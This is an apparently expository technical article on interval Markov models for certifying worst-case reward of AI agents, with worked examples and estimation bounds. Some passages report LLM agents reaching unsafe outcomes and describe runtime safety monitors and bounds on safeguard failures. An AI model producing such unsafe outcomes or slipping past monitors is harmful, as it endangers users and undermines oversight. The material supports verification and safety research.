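# Interval Markov models for certifying an AI agent's reward under uncertain dynamics

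## What an interval model guarantees about an agent

An interval Markov model describes a system that moves at random among a finite number of states, with a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each move instead of an exact value. Engineers and computer scientists use these models to certify systems whose probabilities they know only roughly, often because they estimated them from a limited record of past runs. An algorithm computes the worst and best results that any probabilities within the bounds could produce. If the system is an AI agent and the result is its reward, the worst case is a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. This guarantee depends on the probability bounds and the rest of the model, so a claim about an agent's reward has to state both.

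### States, rewards and policies

The model starts from a list of states. A state summarizes the agent and its surroundings at one time step, and it must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the present one, so a table of transition probabilities describes the chain completely. Each row of the table, called a transition row, belongs to one state and lists the probabilities of all possible next states, which sum to 1.

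A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds actions. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, and the pair determines the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to each next state $s'$. A reward, which is a number attached to each step, measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, separates policies that consult the whole history from stationary policies, which look only at the current state. Fixing a stationary policy takes the element of choice out of the model. If the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(s,a)$, the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

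$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,P(s,a,s'),$$

and these numbers form an ordinary Markov chain on the same states. Certifying a finished agent whose policy no longer changes is therefore a question about a chain. The full MDP comes back in when someone is still looking for a good policy.

Our running example is an invented agent with a fixed policy and three states. In the Working state, it handles requests and earns a reward of 1 per step. After an error, it enters the Recovering state and earns 0. In the Broken state, it earns 0 until someone restarts it.

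Rewards add up over time, and there is more than one way to add them. One can take the total up to a deadline, or a discounted total in which later rewards count for less. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the natural figure is the gain, the long-run average reward per step from a given starting state:

$$g(s) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\, E\big[\,r(X_0)+\dots+r(X_{n-1}) \,\big|\, X_0=s\,\big],$$

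where $X_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $r$ is the reward. In the example, the gain is simply the share of its time that the agent can expect to spend Working in the long run.

### Checking a property against every behaviour

Probabilistic model checking computes an agent's expected reward from a mathematical description of the system, taking into account all possible runs and weighting each by its probability. Averaging the reward over a sample of runs leaves sampling error and can miss rare failures. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model-checking program Storm, describes three steps. The user builds a model, the program solves a set of equations for the property in question, and it can then return further information, such as the policy that achieves the best value.

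The property must be precise enough for a program to evaluate. Troffaes and Škulj (2013), in *Model checking for imprecise Markov chains*, give the example of a machine that is either working or broken. The property is that, with probability at least 0.99, the machine reaches within 20 steps a working state from which the chance of a breakdown in the next 10 steps is at most 0.01. No practical number of test runs could show with certainty whether this holds. Given the transition probabilities, a model checker can calculate whether it does, evaluating the inner condition first and then the outer one.

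*Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* (Termine, Antonucci and colleagues, 2021) uses a smaller example from a textbook, a communication channel that loses each message with probability 0.1. The probability of losing a message within seven steps must be at most 0.25. A delivery cycle takes three steps, so two attempts can finish within seven steps. The probability of at least one loss is therefore $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which meets the requirement.

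### From point estimates to intervals

That verdict holds for a loss rate of exactly 0.1. With a loss rate of $p$, the probability of a loss within seven steps is $1-(1-p)^2$, which exceeds 0.25 when $p$ is above about 0.134. Suppose the 0.1 came from a test in which ten messages out of a hundred went missing. A channel that really loses 14 percent of its messages, and so fails the requirement, would produce ten or fewer losses in such a test about one time in six. Although the computation is exact, the estimated loss rate could easily be off by enough to reverse the verdict.

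Small errors can accumulate in larger models. The tutorial by Volk and colleagues uses a children's board game as its running example, in which players throw a six-sided die to gather fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The model has about 22,500 states, and with a fair die the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. The tutorial then lets the probability of each face differ from the fair value of 1/6 by up to 1/36. The best policy's probability of winning is then 0.4315 with the least favourable die and 0.7961 with the most favourable. These small changes to the die affect the result much more than the players' choices do.

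A modeller who writes down exact transition probabilities may draw conclusions that the available information does not support. De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008) call this fault "unwarranted precision" in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour*. The common remedy is to take derivatives at the estimated probabilities to see how fast the result changes. However, derivatives describe only small deviations from the estimates, and the true probabilities may be further away. The alternative is to specify the whole set of probabilities that the modeller finds believable and let them vary over all of it.

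An interval model does this in the simplest way. For each pair of states it has a lower bound $l(s,s')$ and an upper bound $u(s,s')$, and a row $p$ is allowed in state $s$ if

$$l(s,s') \le p(s') \le u(s,s') \ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s'} p(s') = 1.$$

In an interval MDP the bounds also depend on the action. For the three-state agent they are as follows.

| From | To Working | To Recovering | To Broken | Reward per step |
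|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 1 |
| Recovering | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 |
| Broken | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0 |

Each row must sum to 1, so the probabilities in it cannot vary independently. If the probability of staying in Working is at its lowest, 0.80, the other two must be at their highest, 0.15 and 0.05, to bring the total to 1. If it is at its highest, 0.92, the remaining 0.08 can be divided between Recovering and Broken in slightly different ways. From Broken, the agent can only move to Working or stay in Broken, so one probability determines the other.

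The table also determines which moves are possible. The support of a row, meaning the set of next states with probability above zero, is the same in every allowed model, because each move with an interval has a lower bound above zero and the move from Broken to Recovering never happens. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey for readers in AI and formal verification, includes this condition in its definition of an interval MDP. Standard algorithms often rely on it, because a move that is possible in only some of the allowed models can change which states the agent can reach.

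To compute a worst case, researchers imagine an opponent, called nature, who picks the actual rows from those the intervals allow to make the agent's reward as small as possible. This does not assume that the environment is hostile. It covers every allowed model at once, because a reward that is acceptable under nature's choices is acceptable under any other allowed choices. Once the agent's policy is fixed, only nature has choices to make, so the uncertain chain is itself a kind of MDP with nature as the decision-maker. Troffaes and Škulj make the correspondence exact. Nature's actions in a state are the extreme points, or corners, of the set of allowed rows. In the Broken state there are two, one that returns the agent to Working with probability 0.40 and one with probability 0.20, and every other allowed row is a mixture of them.

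The results that nature can force have names. For any quantity $f$ that depends on what the system does, and a set $\mathcal{P}$ of allowed models, the lower and upper expectation are

$$\underline{E}[f] = \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} E_P[f], \qquad \overline{E}[f] = \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} E_P[f],$$

with an infimum and a supremum where no allowed model attains the extreme. A lower or upper probability is the special case in which $f$ is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. From Working, the lower expectation of the next step's reward is 0.80 and the upper expectation is 0.92. As Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, point out, these bounds are tight. Nobody can raise the floor by a cleverer calculation on the same intervals, only by narrowing the intervals or adding further assumptions.

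The lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations. *A Study of Imprecise Markov Chains* (De Cooman, De Bock and Lopatatzidis, 2014) lists this rule among the axioms of lower expectation. Unlike with ordinary expectations, the two quantities can differ. From Working, for example, the lower probability of being in Working at the next step is 0.80 and that of being in Recovering is 0.06, which add up to 0.86. But the lower probability of being in one or the other is 0.95, because the probability of Broken is never above 0.05. Someone who certifies parts of a reward separately and adds the lower bounds will therefore get a valid lower bound for the whole, but it may be lower than necessary, because there may be no single model that is the worst for every part.

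Checking a property against lower and upper probability bounds can have three outcomes. Troffaes and Škulj check whether a four-state interval chain reaches a target within six steps, without entering a forbidden state, with probability at least 0.4. From one starting state, the probability lies between 0.4809 and 0.8685, so the property holds in every allowed model. From a neighbouring state, it lies between 0.1415 and 0.5934, so the property holds in some models but not others, and Troffaes and Škulj count it as not verified. If the upper bound were below 0.4, the property would be false in every allowed model.

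All this becomes tractable if we also assume that the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice of one row does not restrict its choice of any other. The table above is rectangular because nature may pick the worst row in Working and, independently, the worst row in Recovering. It would not be rectangular with a constraint such as "the chance of breaking from Recovering is always three times the chance of breaking from Working". Under rectangularity, an algorithm can find the worst row one state at a time, solving a small linear problem for each. Without it, the problem can become computationally hard. If a real system has such a link and the modeller ignores it, the rectangular set still contains the true model, so the floor remains valid but may be lower than necessary. The modeller must also decide whether nature keeps the same rows permanently or may choose new ones at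 every step.

### Two literatures

Researchers in computer science and in mathematics and statistics developed these ideas largely independently. In computer science, Jonsson and Larsen's *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (1991) labelled transitions with sets of allowed probabilities to form a specification that a concrete system might satisfy or violate. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) put upper and lower bounds on the transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP. It gave an algorithm that bounds the value of a fixed policy in every exact MDP within those bounds, which is the kind of result a reward floor requires. Grand-Clément dates active research on the more general theory of robust MDPs to the mid-2000s, although Satia and Lave wrote about decision processes with imprecise probabilities in 1973. In mathematics and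 statistics, Hartfiel and Seneta began studying "Markov set-chains" in the early 1980s, and Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) presented a general theory of lower and upper expectations. De Cooman and colleagues applied that theory to Markov chains in 2008 and showed that calculating directly with lower and upper expectations is much easier than tracking sets of probabilities. Troffaes and Škulj then added model checking, and Termine and colleagues added rewards, which they tried out on the costs of geriatric hospital departments.

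The split has left two vocabularies. Papers on imprecise probability call an uncertainty set a "credal set", use "separately specified rows" for what robust-MDP papers call "rectangular", and call a worst-case value a "lower expectation". The statistical side mainly studies the imprecise Markov chain, a set of stochastic processes whose transition rows all lie in given sets, one for each state. In the version that De Cooman and colleagues studied in 2014, the individual processes need not be Markov chains, since their rows may depend on the whole past as long as they stay within the sets. Suilen and colleagues find results scattered even within the robust-MDP tradition, with many of the algorithms coming from AI and operations research and the more mature software, such as the model checkers PRISM and Storm, coming from formal verification.

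### The form of the claim

The end product for an agent is a statement of this form: with confidence at least $1-\delta$ over the data, for every model in the intervals, the agent's expected reward is at least $c$. It joins two results of different kinds. A statistical argument establishes that the procedure that turns data $D$ into a set of models $\mathcal{P}(D)$ captures the true model $P^*$ with high probability:

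$$\Pr_D\big(P^* \in \mathcal{P}(D)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A computation then finds a number $c(D)$ such that $E_P[\text{reward}] \ge c(D)$ for every $P$ in $\mathcal{P}(D)$. Whenever the set contains the true model, the floor holds for the true model too, and therefore

$$\Pr_D\big(E_{P^*}[\text{reward}] \ge c(D)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The lower bound $c$ depends on the data, so a second team with a different log of the same agent would get a different $c$. A certificate consists of the bound, the model, the confidence level and the assumptions behind them.

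That statement involves three sorts of uncertainty and treats each differently. The expectation averages over chance within a model, so the floor applies to an average over runs, and a single run can fall well below it. If the true rows of the three-state agent lie in the intervals, a Working agent breaks at the next step with probability at least 0.01, and a Broken agent stays Broken with probability at least 0.60. A stretch of ten steps with no reward therefore has a probability of at least $0.01 \times 0.6^9$, about one in ten thousand. No amount of data about the agent will remove this risk. It matters less over a very long run, because in a precise chain of this kind the average reward along a single run converges to the gain with probability 1.

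The guarantee accounts for uncertainty about the model by holding for every model the intervals allow. The intervals don't specify which of the allowed rows are more likely. Averaging over a probability distribution on the models would usually give a higher figure than the worst case, but that figure would depend on the distribution, and a critic could reject it by choosing another. The worst case requires no such distribution, but it is pessimistic because it can combine the most unfavourable rows in every state, even if no real environment does. Further observation narrows the intervals, which brings the lower and upper expectations closer together.

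The intervals may still miss the true probabilities, and $\delta$ measures this risk. Sangalli and colleagues describe the set of processes as an "error margin" which, "we hope, contains the true process". Statistics can quantify the risk when the data come from suitable sampling. For example, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, derive probabilistic guarantees for interval models learned from samples, for a broad class of properties of an agent's behaviour over time. A miss does not always invalidate the floor. If the three-state agent really breaks from Working with probability 0.005 and recovers correspondingly more often, its row lies outside the table, but the floor still holds because the agent is more reliable than assumed. If the true probability of breaking is 0.08, the floor may be false, and the model checker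 cannot detect this because it takes the intervals as given.

If the floor is 0.7 at 95 percent confidence, every model in the intervals gives the agent a reward of at least 0.7 per step. The 95 percent means that if many data sets were gathered and processed in the same way, at most one in twenty would lead to intervals that leave out the true transition probabilities. It refers to variation in the data, not to the share of models or of the agent's runs that reach 0.7. It also assumes that true transition probabilities exist, and so that the chosen states summarise what matters about the past.

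## Building a finite model of the agent and its environment

The running example started with a finished table of three states. For a real agent, someone must first decide which situations to treat as one state, which probabilities to take as known, and whether the policy is fixed or yet to be chosen. Each decision changes the intervals and therefore the floor.

### Choosing the states

Suppose an engineer merges Recovering and Broken into a single state, Down, since the reward is 0 in both. A Recovering agent returns to Working with probability 0.50 to 0.70 and a Broken agent with probability 0.20 to 0.40, so the interval for leaving Down must run from 0.20 to 0.70. In the worst case, the agent leaves Working with probability 0.20 per step and returns with probability 0.20, so it spends half its time Working. The lower bound on the gain is then 0.50, compared with about 0.60 for the original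 three states. The new bound is valid but looser, because the merged model omits that a Recovering agent usually returns to Working quickly.

Splitting a state also widens the intervals, because each new state has fewer observations. If the agent breaks more often after two errors in a row, the engineer might divide Recovering into one state for a first error and another for a repeated error. Suppose the log contains 200 visits to Recovering, and only 40 of them follow a repeated error. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so the intervals for the repeated-error state will be more than twice as wide as intervals from all 200 visits.

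The states must also contain whatever the property refers to. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) describe a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Its state must record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether its time away has passed the limit. These three yes-or-no variables give at most eight states. Deadlines can require many more states. One of their traffic rules gives a car 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to start moving once the light is green and the road is clear. To check this rule, they add a countdown with 103 possible values, including idle and violation, and pair it with every state of the original model.

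A short time step can make the model's results more sensitive to estimation errors. In the driving models of Wang and colleagues, a step lasts a tenth of a second, and the car can stay in the same abstract state with a probability above 99.9 percent. The results then depend on tiny probabilities of leaving that state, which are hard to estimate. Their conditioning number, which measures how much errors in single transitions can grow in the final result, is between 1 and 481 for the household robot and between ten million and a hundred million for the car. A longer step would make a change of state more likely in each step, but it could miss brief events.

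### Separating the policy from the environment

Engineers often know the policy exactly, because they have the program or the network's weights, and know the environment only from observation. It helps to keep the two apart. Suppose that a Recovering agent retries a failed request with probability 0.7 and asks a person for help with probability 0.3. A retry leads to Working with probability 0.4 to 0.6, and a request for help does so with probability 0.8 to 0.9. The overall probability of returning to Working then lies between

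$$0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.8=0.52 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.9=0.69.$$

If the developers later change the policy to an even split, they can calculate the new range, 0.60 to 0.75, without new observations. An engineer who estimates a single chain for the policy and environment together needs only one row per state, instead of one per state and action, but every change of policy makes the old data unreliable. The single chain is most useful for agents whose policy nobody can inspect.

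Checking a fixed policy $\pi$ means computing the worst reward that nature can force on it. Computing a robust policy means searching for the policy whose worst reward is highest:

$$c_\pi=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}E_P^\pi[\text{reward}], \qquad c^*=\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}E_P^\pi[\text{reward}].$$

If the search includes $\pi$, the floor $c^*$ is at least as high as $c_\pi$, but it is guaranteed only for the new policy, not for an agent that keeps its old one. The new policy may also do worse in ordinary conditions, because the search compares policies only by their worst case.

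When an agent's choices are unknown, one can also take the minimum over its policies. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) defines the worst case this way, over a given set of strategies. In its example, an agent must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid a moving obstacle on the way with probability at least 0.7. Such a lower bound holds for every strategy in the set, but a single bad strategy can make it too low to be useful.

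### Grouping a continuous state space

Many agents act on continuous quantities such as speed, position or temperature, which have infinitely many values. Abstraction turns such a system into a finite model. The engineer divides the state space into regions $R_1,\dots,R_m$, treats each region as one state, and bounds the probability of moving from one to another:

$$l(i,j)=\inf_{x\in R_i}\Pr(X_{t+1}\in R_j\mid X_t=x),\qquad u(i,j)=\sup_{x\in R_i}\Pr(X_{t+1}\in R_j\mid X_t=x).$$

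In an invented example, a machine has a load $x$ between 0 and 1 and is overloaded when $x$ is 0.5 or more. The next load is $0.5x+w$, where $w$ is random and uniform between 0 and 0.5, so the probability of overload at the next step is $x$. If the region "normal" covers all loads below 0.5, its probability of moving to "overloaded" ranges from 0 to 0.5. Splitting "normal" at 0.25 gives two regions, whose probabilities of overload range from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.25 to 0.5. Each interval is half as wide as the original, but the model has one more state.

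These intervals involve no statistical estimation, so they hold for certain if the load formula and the arithmetic are correct. They do require nature to be free to choose a new row at every step, because the exact load changes between visits to the same region. Similarly, if the reward varies within a region, a valid lower bound has to use the lowest value there.

### Verifying a neural policy

A policy can vary across a region, just as the environment can. Bacci and Parker (2022) addressed this variation in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for neural networks trained by trial and error to control a simulated system. These networks choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the exact state. The environment is known and deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy, and the intervals have width only because states are grouped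 into regions.

The method starts from the region of possible initial states and works forward. For each action, it searches the region for the highest and lowest values the network's output can take. The networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so a mixed-integer linear program can describe each network exactly. Such a program is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A final softmax function converts the outputs into probabilities. An action's probability rises with its own output and falls when the other outputs rise, so bounds on the outputs give bounds on the probabilities.

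If the gap between the upper and lower probability of any action is above a chosen threshold, the program splits the region and tries again. It samples 1,000 points in the region to find a cut that separates states where the policy behaves differently. Once the gaps are small enough, it computes where the environment takes each part of the region under each action. Several actions may lead to the same successor, in which case their bounds add up. For a part $\hat s_j$ and a successor region $\hat s'$, the lower bound is

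$$\hat P_L(\hat s_j,\hat s')=\sum_{a:\,\hat E(\hat s_j,a)=\hat s'}\hat\pi_L(\hat s_j,a),$$

where $\hat\pi_L$ is the lowest probability of action $a$ anywhere in the part and $\hat E$ gives the successor region. The upper bound has the same form.

Repeating this for $k$ steps produces an interval MDP, whose "actions" select which part of a region the system is in, not what the agent does. Robust value iteration then repeatedly updates the state values, one step at a time, using the worst allowed row of transition probabilities. This gives the highest probability of failure over all parts and all allowed probabilities. Bacci and Parker prove that, from any exact starting state in the region, the true probability of failure within $k$ steps is at most this maximum.

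They tested the method on three simulated systems: a paddle that must keep a ball bouncing, a car that must not run into the one ahead, and a controller that must keep a pole upright. The bounds depend strongly on the shape and size of the regions, so the table gives the lowest and highest bounds for each system.

| System | Steps | Lowest bound on failure | Highest bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
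| Bouncing ball, small range of starts | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Bouncing ball, large range of starts | 20 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | 0.031 | 0.62 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

For the cruise control, rectangular regions with a loose threshold gave a bound of 0.62 in 29 minutes, while eight-sided regions with a tighter threshold gave a bound of 0.031 in 152 minutes. The highest bounds also came from runs that saved time by merging new regions into larger ones already in the model. Most of the 0.62 bound came from the coarse grouping rather than the policy, though the figure would look alarming to a regulator.

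The horizons are short because Bacci and Parker limited each run to three hours and generally report the longest horizon that finished in that time. Their networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The method bounds only the probability of failure and has no rewards. Adding rewards would be simple, but a model that unfolds for seven steps is not enough to bound a long-run average. That requires a set of regions that the agent never leaves, so that every transition leads to a state already in the model.

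### Adding uncertainty from data

When the environment is only partly known, the modeller has to combine intervals from grouping with intervals from data, which hold with a stated confidence. Suppose the rule $0.5x$ in the load example is unknown, and the modeller estimates it from past loads to within 0.02 in either direction, with 95 percent confidence for all loads at once. An error of 0.02 in the rule shifts the probability of overload by 0.04. For loads from 0.25 to 0.5, the interval widens from 0.25–0.50 to 0.21–0.54 and now holds with 95 percent confidence instead of certainty. Smaller regions would remove the part of the width that comes from grouping, but at least 0.08 would remain until the modeller had more data.

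Gaussian process regression is one way to obtain such a margin. It fits a function to observations and gives a prediction at every point, along with a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty grows with distance from the data, so the intervals are widest in regions the system has rarely visited. The confidence level applies to the whole function, so it covers all the intervals at once. Jackson and colleagues used the technique in 2020 to verify systems with unknown but deterministic dynamics. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how smooth the unknown function is, which the data cannot fully confirm because the function might change sharply between two observations.

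Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, treated a system whose dynamics have a known linear form but whose noise and one parameter are uncertain. Their example is a drone flying in random wind. The wind's distribution is unknown, but samples give information about it. The drone's mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms, with no information about which values are more likely, so they guard against every mass in the range.

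For each wind sample, we can compute the set of positions and speeds that the drone's possible masses could produce. Suppose, as a made-up example, that out of 1,000 samples, this set lies entirely inside a certain region for 620 and at least touches it for 710. Then between 62 and 71 percent of the samples lead into the region, whatever the mass. A standard 95 percent margin for sampling error adds about 0.043 on each side, which gives a probability interval of roughly 0.577 to 0.753. More wind samples would shrink the margin toward zero, but the gap due to the unknown mass would remain until the drone was weighed.

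Badings and colleagues use such intervals to compute a robust policy, not to check an existing one. The policy maximizes the worst-case probability that the system reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps and avoids unsafe states on the way. A controller translates the policy's choice for a region into an input for the drone's exact state. The worst-case probability is also a lower bound for the continuous system, for every mass in the range, with a confidence level the user chooses. This assumes the noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution, so steady gusts from one direction could invalidate the bound. In their experiments, controllers that allowed for the unknown parameter performed better when its value changed.

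### What limits the size of the model

Dividing each variable into ten ranges gives 100 regions for two variables and a million for six. More careful divisions delay this growth but do not prevent it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) name scalability as the main obstacle for methods that follow an agent over many steps in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The most mature tools check one decision at a time. They can show, for example, that a robot never chooses to go forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly off. These checks do not guarantee a minimum reward, because a policy can pass them at every step and still fail as small errors accumulate. Only three of the methods in the survey's main table cover more than one step, and there is no standard set of test problems for comparing them.

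Exact methods are slow even for single decisions. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the survey compares methods for finding all the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one took 12.8 seconds and found about 91 percent of the unsafe inputs. Missing some of them may be acceptable for debugging, but a floor on the reward needs an approximation whose errors can only make the floor too low, never too high.

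Networks with memory are harder still, because their next action depends on an internal state that summarizes the past, and the model has to divide up that state as well. Marzari and colleagues point out that a simple division will include internal states that no real history could produce, and the worst case may come from one of these. Transformers, the networks behind language models, take in histories of varying length, and their attention mechanism does not fit the piecewise linear descriptions that Bacci and Parker used. The survey lists transformers as an open problem.

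### Markov models of language-model agents

Researchers have mostly modelled language-model agents from records of what the agents do, not from the network itself. They reduce each step to a label and estimate a Markov model from the sequence of labels. The policy and the environment are usually both unknown, and the records show their combined behaviour.

Some researchers define the states by hand. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) models a program-repair agent with states such as "Collect information" and "Try to fix the bug", and end states for success and failure. Wang and colleagues ask domain experts to write the yes-or-no conditions that make up a state, and needed 200 to 250 lines of code for each of their two applications. Hand-made states are easy to understand, but someone has to revise them whenever the agent or its tools change.

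Other papers derive the states from the records. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu et al., 2026) grows a decision tree of conditions, such as whether the agent has written any files, and treats each leaf as a state. The conditions are those that best predict which tool the agent will use next. This can be a poor criterion for a reward floor, since two situations may call for the same tool but have very different chances of success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) instead turns each step into a list of numerical features and groups similar steps into clusters.

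A label for the current step may leave out something important about earlier ones. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) address this in *ATLAS* with an algorithm that starts from a tree of all recorded histories and merges branches with similar continuations. Two steps with the same label can then remain separate states if different things tend to follow them. They applied the algorithm to an agent that tests computers for security weaknesses, using 20 runs on each of 12 machines and labelling the steps with a language model.

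Most of these models use point estimates. In one chain from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, the agent goes directly from discovering a weakness to success 30 percent of the time. If that figure came from 6 cases out of 20, a 95 percent interval would run from about 12 to 54 percent. Koohestani and colleagues also use raw frequencies, and leave out unobserved transitions. That suits their aim of flagging unusual behaviour, but it is dangerous when certifying a minimum reward. After 100 visits to a state without a failure, a failure probability of almost 3 percent is still compatible with the data at 95 percent confidence. Wang and colleagues add one to the count of every transition that their experts consider possible, which removes the false zeros but still produces point estimates.

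*TriCEGAR* reports a maximum probability of success and a minimum probability of failure. Both assume the most favourable choice of tools and treat the estimated probabilities as exact. A high minimum probability of failure is a reason to stop the agent, but a low one does not show that the agent is safe, because the agent may choose its tools badly. A guarantee would need the minimum probability of success, or the maximum probability of failure, over all tool choices and all probabilities within the intervals.

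*Measuring the Unmeasurable* comes closest to supplying such intervals. It gives a 95 percent interval for each transition, with a median width of about 0.11 and a maximum of about 0.34 across seven agent designs. For one design, the probability of finishing successfully straight after a tool call is 0.064, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.094. The paper includes this uncertainty in its estimate of the agent's overall reliability, but it does not compute a worst case over all the intervals together. It also tests whether the chain fits the data. On artificial data in which the next step depended on the previous two, a comparison with a longer-memory model rejected the simple chain every time, while a test based only on the time to success never did. On held-out simulated data, the predicted probability of success by a given step was off by at most 0.053. The method has not yet been tested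 on the raw records of standard agent benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues, whose work first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025), tested their model as an alarm. Without it, a household agent running on GPT-4o mini ended in an unsafe outcome in 40.6 percent of cases and completed 59.4 percent of its tasks. When the monitor warned the agent of predicted danger, unsafe outcomes fell to 14.1 percent and completion to 47.7 percent. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe outcomes to 2.6 percent, but the agent then completed only 10.4 percent of its tasks. Each model was built from 30 recorded runs, which was enough for a useful alarm but too few for a certificate. They calculate that formally guaranteeing the household model's probabilities to within 0.1 of the truth, with 95 percent confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

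Two other works are designed to produce bounds. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) extracts a chain from a neural network that generates sequences. It cannot follow every possible output, so it sends low-probability outputs and those it cuts short to separate end states. If 90 percent of the probability reaches a correct result, 3 percent an incorrect one, and 7 percent these end states, the true probability of a correct result lies between 0.90 and 0.97. This interval comes from unexplored outputs rather than sampling, so it is certain to hold if the extracted probabilities are right.

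*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes an upper bound on the probability that an agent violates a security policy when its safeguards make mistakes. If two detectors each miss a leak of personal data 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.25 percent of cases. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the figure can be as high as 5 percent. The paper's bound holds however the errors are correlated. On standard tests for agents that use tools and command lines, the paper reports a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods.

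## Estimating the probability intervals from data

For a real agent, the engineer estimates the intervals from a record of what the agent did, and the stated confidence must hold for all the intervals jointly.

### Counting transitions and dividing the error

For each state $s$, the engineer counts the steps that start there, $N(s)$, and how many of them lead to each next state $s'$, $N(s,s')$. The estimated probability is $\hat p(s,s')=N(s,s')/N(s)$. In an MDP, each action has its own counts. The engineer then puts an interval around each estimate, wide enough that the chance of missing the true probability is at most $\gamma$. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes this as a standard technique. The technique treats $N(s,s')$ like the number of heads in $N(s)$ tosses of a biased coin, so every visit to a state must be an independent draw from the same distribution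 over next states. A log that mixes operating conditions does not meet this requirement.

If each of $m$ intervals has a chance $\gamma$ of missing the true probability, the chance that at least one misses is at most $m\gamma$. This holds even if the errors are related, as they are within a row, whose probabilities sum to 1. To keep the total error probability at or below $\delta$, the engineer therefore sets $\gamma=\delta/m$. In the running example, there are 8 transitions and $\delta=0.05$, so $\gamma=0.00625$ and each interval needs 99.375 percent confidence.

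Papers differ in what they count as a transition. *Robust Parameter Learning* divides the error among all combinations of state, action and next state. In the example, this would make nine shares, including one for the impossible move from Broken to Recovering. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides the error only among transitions whose outcome is uncertain.

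Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval, $\hat p\pm h$, with half-width

$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 samples per state, the half-width in the example is $\sqrt{\ln(320)/2000}\approx 0.054$. If the agent broke in 30 of 1,000 steps from Working, the estimate is 0.03, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.084, so it includes breakage rates almost three times the observed one. A half-width of 0.02 requires about 7,200 samples per state, and a half-width of 0.01 would require four times as many.

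Collecting enough samples from every state can take many steps when the engineer can only watch the agent run. With probabilities near the middle of the earlier intervals, the agent spends about 11 percent of its time in Recovering and about 11 percent in Broken. It must run for about 9,000 steps to visit each of these states 1,000 times, and about 65,000 steps to visit each 7,200 times. An engineer who can start a simulator in any state can sample these two directly, without such long runs.

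Dividing the error has a much smaller effect, because $\gamma$ appears only inside a logarithm. At 1,000 samples per state, the half-width would be 0.080 for a model with 8,000 transitions, compared with 0.054 for one with 8. The larger model needs more samples in total mainly because it has more states.

### Narrower intervals from the same counts

Hoeffding's half-width is the same for every estimate, although frequencies near 0 or 1 fluctuate much less than frequencies near one half. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact binomial interval, uses the actual distribution of the count. If $k$ of $N$ steps made the transition, its ends $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

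$$\Pr(X\ge k\mid p_L)=\frac{\gamma}{2},\qquad \Pr(X\le k\mid p_U)=\frac{\gamma}{2},$$

where $X$ is the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin with that probability. The lower end is 0 if $k=0$, and the upper end is 1 if $k=N$. Any probability outside the interval would make a count at least as extreme as the observed one too unlikely.

Bernstein intervals take the fluctuation into account through the sample variance $v$, which is close to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. A common version has half-width

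$$\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(3/\gamma)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(3/\gamma)}{3(N-1)}.$$

Weissman's bound covers a whole row at once. For a row with $k$ possible next states and a permitted error of $\gamma_{\text{row}}$, it limits the total distance between the true and estimated probabilities:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|p(s')-\hat p(s')\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big((2^k-2)/\gamma_{\text{row}}\big)}{N}}.$$

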